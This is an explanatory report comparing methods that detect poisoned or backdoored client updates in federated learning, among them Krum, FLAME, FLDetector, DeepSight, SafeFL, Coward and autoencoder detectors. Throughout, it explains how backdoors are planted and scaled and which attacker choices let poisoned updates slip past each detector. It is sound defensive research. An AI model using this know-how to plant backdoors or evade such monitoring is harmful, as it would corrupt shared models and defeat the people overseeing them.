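# Supervised versus unsupervised detection of poisoned models in federated learning

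## What is a poisoned client update, and what can the server see of it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. The owners, known as clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, which merges the results. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on such systems, lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating of small firms at WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

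In federated learning, training data stays with the clients, which keeps it private but also prevents the server from checking how a client trained. An attacker who controls a client can send back a model altered to do harm, and the server has to detect this from the model alone. Some detectors only compare or probe the returned models, some are fitted to clean examples, and others are classifiers trained on models labelled clean or poisoned. Which type is worth building depends on what a poisoned model looks like to the server.

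### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the field its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. In round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each one the current global model, which is just a long vector of parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, makes some passes of ordinary gradient descent over its own $n_k$ training examples, and ends up with a different vector $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the returned vectors, giving more weight to clients with more data:

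$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

The client update is the difference between what the client returns and what it received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Because the weights add up to one, the same rule can be written as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k ,$$

so each round moves the global model by the average of the updates. Then the next round begins, with a new set of clients.

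A poisoned update is one an attacker made to damage the global model or plant hidden behaviour in it. A benign update comes from a client that trained honestly on its own data, even if those data are unusual.

### How one update can replace the model

Averaging looks like a protection in itself, since one bad client among ten has only a tenth of the say. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that it isn't. Suppose $m$ clients with equally large datasets take part in a round, and the last of them wants the global model to become some model $X$ of its own. It sends the update $m(X - w_t)$, and the server computes

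$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big[\,m(X - w_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\Delta_i\Big] = X + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\Delta_i \approx X .$$

The last step holds best when training has nearly converged, because the honest updates then mostly cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement. It works because the averaging rule doesn't limit the size of an update. An attacker who doesn't know the right scaling factor can increase it each round and check whether the planted behaviour has appeared.

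How To Backdoor Federated Learning tested scaled updates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The server selected 10 of 100 clients each round. One attacker sending a scaled update in one round immediately made the planted behaviour succeed almost 100% of the time, without reducing the global model's accuracy on ordinary images. The single-round attack failed when the attacker only added bad examples to its training data and did not scale the update. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who scaled its updates needed to control 1% of the clients to match an unscaled attack that used 20%.

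Those results are from 2018, and the server had no defence. Later writers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates it as highly effective but less realistic in practice than a slower attack in which malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds. (If only one client does this, the effect may fade as honest clients continue training the model.) In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) still treat a backdoor combined with model replacement as their main threat.

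An attacker can also plant a backdoor without scaling up the update. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) built an attack that changes the layers the backdoor depends on while keeping the update's size and direction inconspicuous. Over 200 rounds, it reached a 100% success rate against plain averaging. Heavily scaled updates are easy to notice, so the hard cases for a detector are mostly subtler updates like these.

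### What the attacker wants and where it interferes

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the crudest versions, the attacker sends random noise or flips the sign of the honest update so that the model moves away from the solution. In subtler versions, the attacker estimates the mean and spread of the benign updates and shifts every parameter as far as possible without standing out from that spread. Nakada and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks eventually become noticeable because accuracy on clean data falls.

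A backdoor does not have this weakness. It is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and act normally on the rest, and the pattern or feature that sets it off is the trigger. Many papers speak of "targeted attacks", a wider term that also takes in attacks with no added pattern at all, such as teaching a digit classifier to read every 7 as a 5. Four kinds of trigger come up again and again in the experiments:

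- A pixel patch is a small fixed pattern that the attacker stamps onto an image, as in the early BadNets attack. In the distributed version several clients each train on one piece of the patch, and the whole patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.
- A blended pattern is a faint overlay mixed into the image, $x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha p$, where $x$ is the image, $p$ the pattern and $\alpha$ a small number that sets how visible it is.
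- A semantic feature is something already in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the model classify green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Nobody has to edit the picture for the backdoor to fire. In text, the opening of a particular sentence can do the same job.
- Edge-case inputs are genuine but rare examples from the tail of the data. Zhang and colleagues describe the use of digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical handwriting, against a model trained on the much tidier MNIST digits. Honest clients hold few examples like these, so their training does little to correct the model on them.

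Attacks also differ, independently of the distinctions above, in where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data (flipped labels, stamped images) and then trains as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters or the training procedure that produces them. The scaling step above is model poisoning. Zhang and colleagues put most of the well-known federated backdoors in a third, hybrid group, because the attacker poisons the data and then scales, clips or steers the update.

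An update from pure data poisoning comes from ordinary training, so one would expect its size and shape to show fewer oddities than those of an update from model poisoning. However, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites quantitative work which found that poisoning with wrong labels can be largely ineffective in federated learning, because averaging dilutes it. Attackers add model poisoning to overcome this dilution, which gives a detector more to find.

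### What the server has to judge by

According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022), the operator of an ordinary federated server can know the global model after every round, each client's trained model or its gradients, the identifiers of participating clients, which labels each client holds, and sometimes the size of its dataset. But not every system reveals the labels, and Nakada and colleagues assume a server that cannot directly obtain a client's mix of classes.

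A detector can use three kinds of evidence. The first is the update's parameters: how long the update vector is, which way it points compared with the others, and which layers it changes most. The second is behaviour, since the server has a working model from each client and can run it on test inputs. These inputs are either made up or taken from server-held data, a small dataset that the server owns and trusts. The third is the client's history, if the client returns often enough under a stable identifier. The defence of Subramanian and colleagues uses parameters and history, and it requires stable pseudonyms for the clients but no clean data on the server.

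Poisoned updates are hard to detect mainly because honest updates also differ from one another. Client data are usually non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), which here means that the clients' datasets differ in distribution. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining property of federated learning, since what one person types or photographs is not representative of what everyone does. Experimenters often imitate it by dividing the classes unevenly among clients. For one experiment in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) sorted the MNIST digits by label and gave each client two slices, so that most clients had only two digits. An honest client with only 3s and 8s will push the global model towards answering 3 or 8, so the update the server receives can look a lot like a poisoned one.

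Researchers disagree about how much this hampers detection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that the server should accept even local models that have low accuracy and lie far from the global model, because federated learning is meant to learn from unusual clients, and that this wide spread makes malicious updates harder to spot. Li and colleagues found that the drift of honest clients was small compared with the gap between honest and malicious updates. But they tested only sign flipping, added noise and model replacement, and none of their attackers shaped its updates to evade the detector. Both groups can therefore be right, about different attackers.

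### When the server sees only the sum

All of the above assumes that the server can look at updates one at a time. Secure aggregation prevents this with a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all that averaging needs. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

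Say three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and do all sums modulo 100. The first and second agree on the mask 30, the first and third on 55, and the second and third on 20. The first client sends 4 + 30 + 55 = 89. The second sends 7 − 30 + 20 = −3, which is 97 modulo 100, and the third sends 2 − 55 − 20 = −73, which is 27. Each number looks random on its own. Their total is 213, or 13 modulo 100, which is 4 + 7 + 2. The full protocol does this for vectors with millions of entries, and has extra steps to recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

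A server that runs this protocol cannot tell that a poisoned update is in the sum, let alone who sent it. It also cannot collect individual updates to train a detector. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) rules out inspecting updates even without secure aggregation, because an update can be enough to reconstruct part of a client's training data. Designers of detectors mostly assume that the server does not run such a protocol. As recently as September 2026, Subramanian and colleagues assumed a server that observes every local update.

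### Three kinds of detector

The useful way to sort detectors is by what their designers fit them to.

An unsupervised detector is not trained on labelled models. It compares the updates in a round with one another or with earlier rounds, or probes how they behave, and flags those that stand out. A clean-only detector, also called one-class or semi-supervised, is fitted to examples that the defender knows or assumes to be benign, and flags whatever departs from them. A supervised detector is a classifier trained on both models labelled benign and models labelled malicious. It is called a meta-classifier because its inputs are themselves models, or features taken from models. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the basic recipe, in which half of the training models carry a backdoor. The defender usually has to make these training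 models itself, and those it makes are called shadow models.

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised detection is slightly blurred. Subramanian and colleagues' defence compares new updates with a record of those it has already accepted, which is close to having clean examples. It still counts as unsupervised when it builds that record during training, because nobody has confirmed that the accepted updates are clean.

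The papers use inconsistent terminology. Li and colleagues present a single framework as suited to "both the unsupervised and semi-supervised settings", meaning that it needs no malicious examples. They fit their detector to updates from training on a public dataset with no attacker involved, so in this report's terms it is clean-only.

### Hits, false alarms and attack success

Suppose 100 updates arrive, 20 malicious and 80 benign, and the detector flags 18 of the malicious ones and 8 of the benign ones. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates it flags, 18/20 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign updates it flags, 8/80 or 10%.

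Whether a 10% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how common attackers are. If only 2 of the 100 updates were malicious, the same two rates would give about 2 correct flags and 10 false ones, so most of the clients the server removed would be honest. With non-IID data, those honest clients are likely to be the ones with unusual data.

Both rates depend on where the designer sets the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious update above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two malicious updates score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious update scores higher in five of the six malicious–benign pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUC means the scores rank the updates well, but it does not guarantee that anyone can find a good threshold in advance.

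Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs on which the global model gives the output the attacker wants. If the attacker wants "bird" and the model gives that label to 930 of 1,000 stamped images, the rate is 93%. It measures the global model, not the detector. A healthy model can score above zero. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a failed attack scored 10% because a tenth of the pictures really were birds.

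A detector's detection rate can differ from how well it prevents the attack. It may miss several weak poisoned updates and the attack still fails, because averaging dilutes them. It may also catch nine out of ten poisoned updates but miss a scaled one that replaces the model.

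## How do unsupervised detectors decide which updates are malicious?

An unsupervised detector scores every update and removes those that score above a cut-off. Its designer has no labelled examples for setting the cut-off, so it has to come from the updates themselves, usually from their median or how they cluster. This works if poisoned updates differ from honest ones in whatever the score measures, and if there are enough honest updates to determine the median or form the main cluster.

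Scoring updates by their distance from the median can fail when an honest client has unusual data. Suppose seven clients each send an update with two parameters. Five honest clients with ordinary data send (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, 0), (1.1, 0), (1.0, −0.1) and (1.0, 0). An honest client with unusual data sends (0.2, 0.9), and a malicious client sends (0.9, 0.3). The server takes the median of each coordinate, which gives (1.0, 0), and scores each update by its distance from that point. The ordinary clients score 0.10 or less. The malicious client scores √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32, and the unusual one scores √(0.8² + 0.9²) = 1.20.

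The honest client with unusual data scores higher than the attacker, so the server flags it first. A cut-off of 0.5 removes that client but keeps the attacker, and a cut-off of 0.2 removes both. No cut-off removes only the attacker. The AUC is still 5/6 because the attacker outscores five of the six honest clients.

### Distances and clusters within a round

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, asked how a server can train a model when some of the machines reporting to it are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything. They proved that no weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one such machine. Colluding attackers can also defeat a server that picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker sends an update so remote that it pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones.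 Another sends an update at exactly that average, which then has the smallest total, so the server picks it.

Their own rule, Krum, leaves remote vectors out of the sum. If the server receives $n$ updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and expects at most $f$ malicious ones, the score of update $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several.

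In the seven-update example with $f = 1$, each update's score is the sum of the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The update (1.0, 0) has the lowest score, 0.04, so Krum selects it. The other ordinary updates score 0.09, the malicious one 0.37 and the unusual one 4.88. Krum therefore avoids the malicious update here, but a server that discarded the highest-scoring update would discard an honest one.

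Krum's guarantee needs $2f + 2 < n$, so attackers must be a minority. It also needs the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with a small spread:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert .$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from it, and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with the number of attackers. For ten clients, two of them malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives $\eta = 6$. The typical distance of an honest update from the gradient would then have to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. This condition is hard to meet even when all machines sample from the same data, and federated clients with non-IID data don't draw from one distribution.

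Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, compared angles instead of distances and did not rely on filtering alone. The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of returned models,

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert} ,$$

and feeds these distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points by density and decides for itself how many groups there are. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size at just over half of the models, so that at most one cluster can form, and the server discards every model outside it. It then clips the remaining updates, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit taken from the round itself. Finally it adds random noise to the averaged model.

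Clustering, clipping and noise each counter a different kind of attacker. Clustering removes models that point in an unusual direction because the attacker trained them hard on the backdoor. Clipping limits models that the attacker scaled up. Noise counters poisoned models that look ordinary in both direction and size. Because the other two steps have already weakened the attack, the server can add less noise, so the model loses less accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee clustering will find every backdoored model, because an attacker controls both the angle and the length of its update.

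Letting the number of clusters vary also makes a detector harder to evade. If it always sorts updates into two clusters, an attacker can plant two different backdoors in the same round, and the updates carrying at least one of them are likely to be grouped with honest updates.

FLAME's clustering step discards many honest clients. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran FLAME on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, and it classified only 57% of the clients correctly. The server threw away the updates of the other 43%, who were also honest. This is close to the most that FLAME can discard, since the rule requires only one cluster of just over half the models.

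In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) reported something similar for FLGuard, a defence from Nguyen's group that also filters and clips updates. On a word-prediction task with 10 malicious clients among 100, FLGuard removed every poisoned model, but only 20.4% of the models it removed were poisoned, so it also removed the models of about 39 of the 90 honest clients.

More uneven client data can also hide the attacker. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked at the lengths of updates from 100 clients with strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data. The malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. Their tests most often misjudged the honest clients with the longest and most variable updates. They then compared several detectors on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with one attacker among the ten clients in each round. FLAME caught the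 attacker 100% of the time when the data was mildly uneven, but 9% of the time when it was strongly uneven. With strongly uneven data, it also flagged 32% of the honest updates, and the backdoor worked on every triggered input.

Designers still rely on distance. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (July 2026) deals with clients whose training data contain anomalous traffic. The server sorts the client models into two clusters, computes each cluster's average distance from the previous global model, and leaves the farther cluster out of the average. As described, this method always excludes at least one client, even when nothing is wrong. It also would not help in the seven-update example, where the malicious update has length 0.95 and the longest update, at 1.10, comes from an ordinary honest client.

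### Consistency from one round to the next

An attacker that looks normal within a round may still behave oddly over several rounds. FLDetector, a system that later papers use as a standard rival, has the server predict each client's next update from that client's own past. Suppose the client's last update was $g_i^{t-1}$ and the global model has since moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$. An honest client is still working on the same data, so its new update should be roughly

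$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) .$$

$H^t$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. The server can't compute it exactly, so it uses an approximation from recent rounds. For example, if the model has one parameter, the last gradient was 2.0, the Hessian is 3 and the parameter moved by −0.1, the server predicts a gradient of 2.0 + 3 × (−0.1) = 1.7. A client that sends 1.75 is off by 0.05, and one that sends 0.6 is off by 1.1.

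The server averages each client's prediction errors over a window of rounds to get a suspicion score, so one bad prediction isn't enough to flag a client. *FedSECA* (2024) used a window of ten rounds when it reran FLDetector as a baseline. The server then uses the gap statistic to estimate how many clusters the scores form. If there is more than one, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the group with the lower scores. Otherwise, it keeps every client.

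FLDetector therefore works only if honest clients' updates can be predicted from a single shared Hessian and malicious clients' updates are unpredictable round after round. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains how both assumptions can fail. On strongly non-IID data, one matrix cannot fit all the honest clients. And because the score is averaged over past rounds, a client that has behaved well still has a good score when it first attacks. The paper proposes FLANDERS, a detector that treats the updates as a time series and does not require the same clients to be malicious in every round. In tests run by its own designers with 20% of clients malicious, FLANDERS found all the malicious clients and flagged no honest ones under every attack but one.

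Dou and colleagues report independent results for FLDetector under conditions that should suit it. All clients took part in every round, and the attackers attacked in every round. If a client misses a round, the server has no fresh update from which to predict the next one. With 30% of the clients malicious, a detector that accepted every client would classify 70% correctly. Against scaled updates on CIFAR-10, FLDetector classified 100% correctly. When some attackers sent scaled updates and others used a distributed trigger, its accuracy was 69%, slightly worse than accepting every client. With no attackers present, its accuracy was 65%, evidently because the gap statistic had found a second cluster among the honest clients.

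### Reading the output layer

Rieger and colleagues objected to removing outliers, because an honest client with unusual data is an outlier too. Their detector, DeepSight, tries to work out what sort of data each model was trained on. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per label, and training on many examples with the same label changes that neuron's parameters most. The server can therefore roughly estimate a client's mix of labels from its update, without seeing the labels themselves.

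For each output neuron $i$ the server adds up the absolute changes in its parameters, which gives an "energy" $E_i$, and then normalises:

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2} .$$

Because $C_i$ is normalised, an attacker cannot change it by multiplying the whole update by a constant. The server then counts the neurons whose $C_i$ is above a threshold. The threshold is 1% of the model's largest $C_i$, or $1/P$ of it if the model has fewer than 100 outputs, where $P$ is the number of outputs. A model trained on many kinds of example has a high count, while one trained heavily on a backdoor has a low count because most of the change is in the attacker's target output. The server labels a model suspicious if its count is below half the median.

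In a model with ten outputs, the threshold is a tenth of the maximum squared energy. An honest client whose energies all lie between 3 and 5 has squared energies between 9 and 25. Its threshold is at most 2.5, so all ten exceed it and the count is 10. A malicious client has energy 10 on the target neuron and at most 3 on the others. Its threshold is 10, and only the target neuron exceeds it, so the count is 1. If most clients resemble the honest one, the median count is 10 and any count below 5 is suspicious.

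DeepSight combines that label with clustering. The server groups the models by the similarity of their training data, which it infers from the values $C_i$, the angles between changes in the output layer, and how each model's output probabilities on 20,000 random inputs differ from the global model's. The random inputs are meaningless as pictures or sentences, but models trained on similar data shift the probabilities in similar ways. The server rejects a whole cluster if at least a third of its members are labeled suspicious, and it clips the remaining updates.

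In Rieger and colleagues' main experiments, on word prediction and on detecting attacks in household devices' network traffic, DeepSight removed every poisoned model and no benign ones. In the network experiment, attack examples made up half of the malicious clients' training data. When that share was 8% or 10%, DeepSight missed 6 of 25 poisoned models, and at 5% it missed all of them.

The attack still failed, because a backdoor trained that weakly must be scaled up to survive the averaging, and clipping prevents that. Rieger and colleagues designed the defense so that the filter catches strongly trained backdoors and clipping stops weakly trained ones. When they tested the two layers separately against a single simple backdoor, clipping alone left an attack success rate of 87.5% and filtering alone left 0%. Against a complex backdoor made of 13 phases of a botnet's traffic, clipping alone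 left 11.5% and filtering alone left 42.9%. With both in place, the rate was never above 1.1%.

DeepSight assumes that honest clients hold varied labels, instead of assuming that honest updates look alike. It therefore treats a client's data as a sign of poisoning if the client holds only 3s and 8s while the others hold all ten digits. If that client is clustered with more varied clients, their votes may keep its update from being rejected. If it is in a cluster of its own, no other clients can outvote the decision to flag it as suspicious.

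### Probing the returned models with test inputs

The server can also ignore the parameters and test how each returned model behaves on inputs that the server supplies. It has no client data, so it must generate these inputs or get them from another source.

Dou and colleagues make them. In their system, SafeFL, the server spends the first 25 to 30 rounds saving the global models. Because poisoned updates could already corrupt these, it sorts the returned models into clusters each round and averages only the largest cluster. It then looks for a set of 100 artificial examples that would reproduce the training it has just watched. Starting from a saved model $w^{\alpha}$, it trains on the artificial inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ for $\Delta$ steps to get a model $\hat w$, and adjusts the examples to reduce the gap to the model that the clients actually reached:

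$$\min_{X,\,Y}\ \lVert \hat w - w^{\alpha+\Delta} \rVert^2 .$$

The examples only have to give malicious models a different loss (the usual measure of error in training) from honest ones, so they need not look like client data. One variant of SafeFL accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median. Dou and colleagues point out that this flags half the clients regardless of how many are malicious, so their second variant, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and accepts the largest cluster. They report that on CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly across all the attacks they tested, and 100% with no attack.

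These figures need some caution because the printed results have two problems. The median variant should accept about half of the clients when nobody is attacking, but the paper reports that it accepts 94% on CIFAR-10. The columns for false alarms and misses also appear to have swapped labels. In one test with 30% malicious clients, the paper reports a false positive rate of 100%, no misses and an accuracy of 70% for FLDetector. Those error rates would give an accuracy of 30%. Swapping them, so that FLDetector accepts every client, gives the reported 70%. The accuracies are therefore safer to use than the two error rates.

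SafeFL also relies on an honest majority both when it builds the artificial data and when it accepts the largest cluster of losses. If attackers formed the largest cluster in the early rounds, the server would build its test from their models.

In BackdoorIndicator (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the server trains the global model on randomly labeled images unrelated to the task before sending the model to clients. If the task is to classify photographs, for example, these images could be handwritten characters. Honest training should make the model stop predicting the random labels. But training a backdoor into the model tends to preserve an earlier backdoor with the same target label, so a malicious client's model should still predict the attacker's target label for the images the server gave that label. The server flags a client if, for any class, its model predicts the assigned label for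 more than 95% of these images.

Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. An honest model may arbitrarily put nearly all the handwritten characters in one class, and the server then mistakes it for a malicious one. In Li, Gu and colleagues' main tests, with a single attacker using plain or stealthier attacks, BackdoorIndicator wrongly flagged between 23% and 35% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 and between 43% and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

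The detection system Coward has the server plant a harmless backdoor, called a watermark, in the global model and check whether it survives each client's training. The server adds a trigger to a fifth of 1,000 unrelated images and trains the model to put those images in one chosen class. When two backdoors have different target labels, the later one suppresses the earlier, so planting another backdoor nearly erases the watermark, while honest training weakens it only a little. The server flags a client if its model puts fewer than 5% of the watermarked images in the chosen class. Because a high score counts as a sign of honesty, an honest model's overconfidence does less damage than in tests that treat a high score as suspicious.

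Coward detected at least 98% of single attackers using a plain backdoor on three datasets and flagged fewer than 10% of honest updates. Li, Gu and colleagues chose the 5% cut-off based on experiments. Raising it to 20% increased the false positive rate from 2.6% to 13.9%, mostly because models trained on clients' very skewed data lose more of the watermark.

### Does needing no labels make a detector independent of the attack?

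Unsupervised detectors need no examples of attacks, but their designers still have to decide what to measure, and that decision depends on what they expect attackers to do. This is true even of FLAME, which Nguyen and colleagues present as free of strong assumptions about the attacker's strategy, and of the detector by Dou and colleagues, who had a similar goal.

Li, Gu and colleagues tested the same detectors on different client data and against different attackers. One of the detectors, FoolsGold, flags clients whose updates are too similar to one another, on the assumption that colluding attackers share a goal and honest clients don't. Each table cell gives the percentage of malicious updates caught, then the percentage of honest updates wrongly flagged.

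| Detector | One attacker, mildly uneven data (CIFAR-100) | One attacker, strongly uneven data (CIFAR-100) | 30% attackers, same backdoor (CIFAR-10) | 30% attackers, different backdoors (CIFAR-10) | 70% attackers, same backdoor (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 98 / 22 | 2 / 33 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 57 | 29 / 99 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 34 | 38 / 48 | 100 / 13 |
| FLAME | 97 / 23 | 5 / 33 | 100 / 14 | 55 / 19 | 31 / 58 |
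| DeepSight | 39 / 33 | 75 / 65 | 4 / 15 | 3 / 31 | 2 / 55 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 95 / 47 | 76 / 44 | 99 / 30 | 98 / 39 | 99 / 45 |
| Coward | 98 / 3 | 98 / 9 | 100 / 7 | 99 / 7 | 100 / 11 |

FoolsGold detects every attacker when they all plant the same backdoor, even when they make up 70% of the clients. It detects fewer than half when each attacker plants a different backdoor, and none when there is only one attacker. FLAME also does worse when attackers plant different backdoors, even when their number doesn't increase.

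Most of these designs assume a benign majority. *FedUP* (2025) claims that existing detection techniques become ineffective without one. The table supports this for Multi-Krum and FLAME, which flag a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones when 70% of clients are attackers. The claim does not hold for BackdoorIndicator and Coward, which test each model separately and don't rely on what the majority looks like. Li, Gu and colleagues write that Coward consistently caught more than 99% of multiple attackers, but their own results show that it caught 86.2% when 70% of the clients each planted a different backdoor, and the attack success rate rose to 24.7%.

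Even when most clients are benign, some rounds may not have a benign majority. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about 14% of rounds. A backdoor that evades detection in one of those rounds may persist for some time.

DeepSight may also do so badly in the table because it had too few updates per round. Rieger and colleagues reported no errors with up to 45% of clients malicious. Dou and colleagues tested DeepSight against a distributed trigger on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious and 100 updates per round, and it classified 88% of clients correctly. Li, Gu and colleagues used the same kind of attack, dataset and share of attackers but only ten updates per round, and DeepSight caught 6% of the malicious ones. Medians and clusters are unreliable when computed from ten points. This explanation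 is a guess, because the last two groups also trained their clients differently, and Li, Gu and colleagues were testing DeepSight as a rival to their own system.

Detectors that probe each model separately don't need a majority of clients to be honest, but they look for a narrower range of attacks. BackdoorIndicator and Coward both look for the side effects of planting a backdoor, so they may miss untargeted attacks, which don't plant one. In Dou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator classified every client correctly when the attackers used a distributed trigger. Under an untargeted attack, the global model's accuracy with BackdoorIndicator in place was 62%, down from 81% with no attack.

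Coward also depends on the attacker choosing a different target label from the server's. In the main experiments, the attacker targeted class 0 and the server's watermark targeted class 8. Li, Gu and colleagues say that two backdoors with the same target tend to coexist, so an attacker who also targeted class 8 could leave the watermark intact and pass as honest.

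## What can a detector learn from clean examples alone?

A clean-only detector learns what a normal update looks like from examples presumed benign, whereas unsupervised detectors learn it from the clients' own updates. The designer collects the clean examples, fits a model to them, scores each new update by how badly it fits the model, and sets a threshold above which the server rejects the update. The designer must also decide where to get the clean examples and how far an honest client's update may differ from them.

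### Reconstruction error

Many designers use an autoencoder as their model of clean updates. This is a neural network in two parts: an encoder compresses the input into a much shorter vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from it. After training on clean updates, the network can rebuild similar ones with little loss. It makes a poor copy $\tilde w$ of an update $w$ that follows different patterns, and the squared distance between the two is the reconstruction error:

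$$\mathrm{Err}(w) = \lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose clean updates have two parameters and the second is always half the first, as in (2, 1). The encoder can store such an update as a single number, its position along a line, and the decoder can rebuild it exactly. The update (2, −1) is not on that line. If the network returns the nearest point on the line, (1.2, 0.6), the squared error is 0.8² + 1.6² = 3.2.

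Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an autoencoder on client models that the server had accumulated before detection began. To keep it small, they gave it only 3,000 randomly chosen weights from one layer. The server can use the errors to reduce a client's weight in the average instead of rejecting the client outright:

$$A_k = \frac{1+\mathrm{Err}_k}{1+\min_j \mathrm{Err}_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}} .$$

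Here $A_k$ is the client's anomaly score, $\alpha_k$ is its weight, and $L$, which the paper sets to 2, controls how sharply the weight falls as the score rises. If three clients with equal datasets have errors of 1, 1 and 9, their anomaly scores are 1, 1 and 5, and their weights are 49%, 49% and 2%.

Their other version rejects every client whose anomaly score is above the round's mean. They tested both on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client, with 20 clients per round and 30% of them abnormal. The version with rejection was almost as accurate as plain averaging was without attackers. However, the method assumes that the accumulated models came from honest clients, which a real server could not easily confirm.

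### Clean updates from central training

A year later, in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li and colleagues changed the source of the clean examples. The server trains the same kind of model centrally on a public dataset and saves the weights after each step. No client takes part, so no attacker can poison the examples.

The server then shortens each saved vector to a random sample of its coordinates, called a surrogate vector, and trains a variational autoencoder on these. In this type of autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a point drawn at random from that distribution. During federated training, the server computes the reconstruction error of each client's surrogate vector, rejects every client whose error is above the round's mean, and averages the rest as usual. Li and colleagues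 argue that attackers cannot learn the threshold in advance because it depends on all the updates in the round.

They ran 100 clients per round. For the untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 of these were malicious. For the backdoors, 20 were malicious on MNIST and 30 on FEMNIST and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment. The image backdoor made the model read a 7 as a 5, and the text backdoor made it classify any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score,

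$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious updates caught, $FP$ the number of honest ones flagged and $FN$ the number of malicious ones missed. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Dataset | Added noise | Sign flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FEMNIST | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment140 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The lowest score, 0.87, is hard to interpret. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a detector would score 0.87 if it caught all the attackers but flagged nine honest clients, or if it flagged no honest clients but missed seven attackers. The second outcome would be much worse for a server trying to stop a backdoor.

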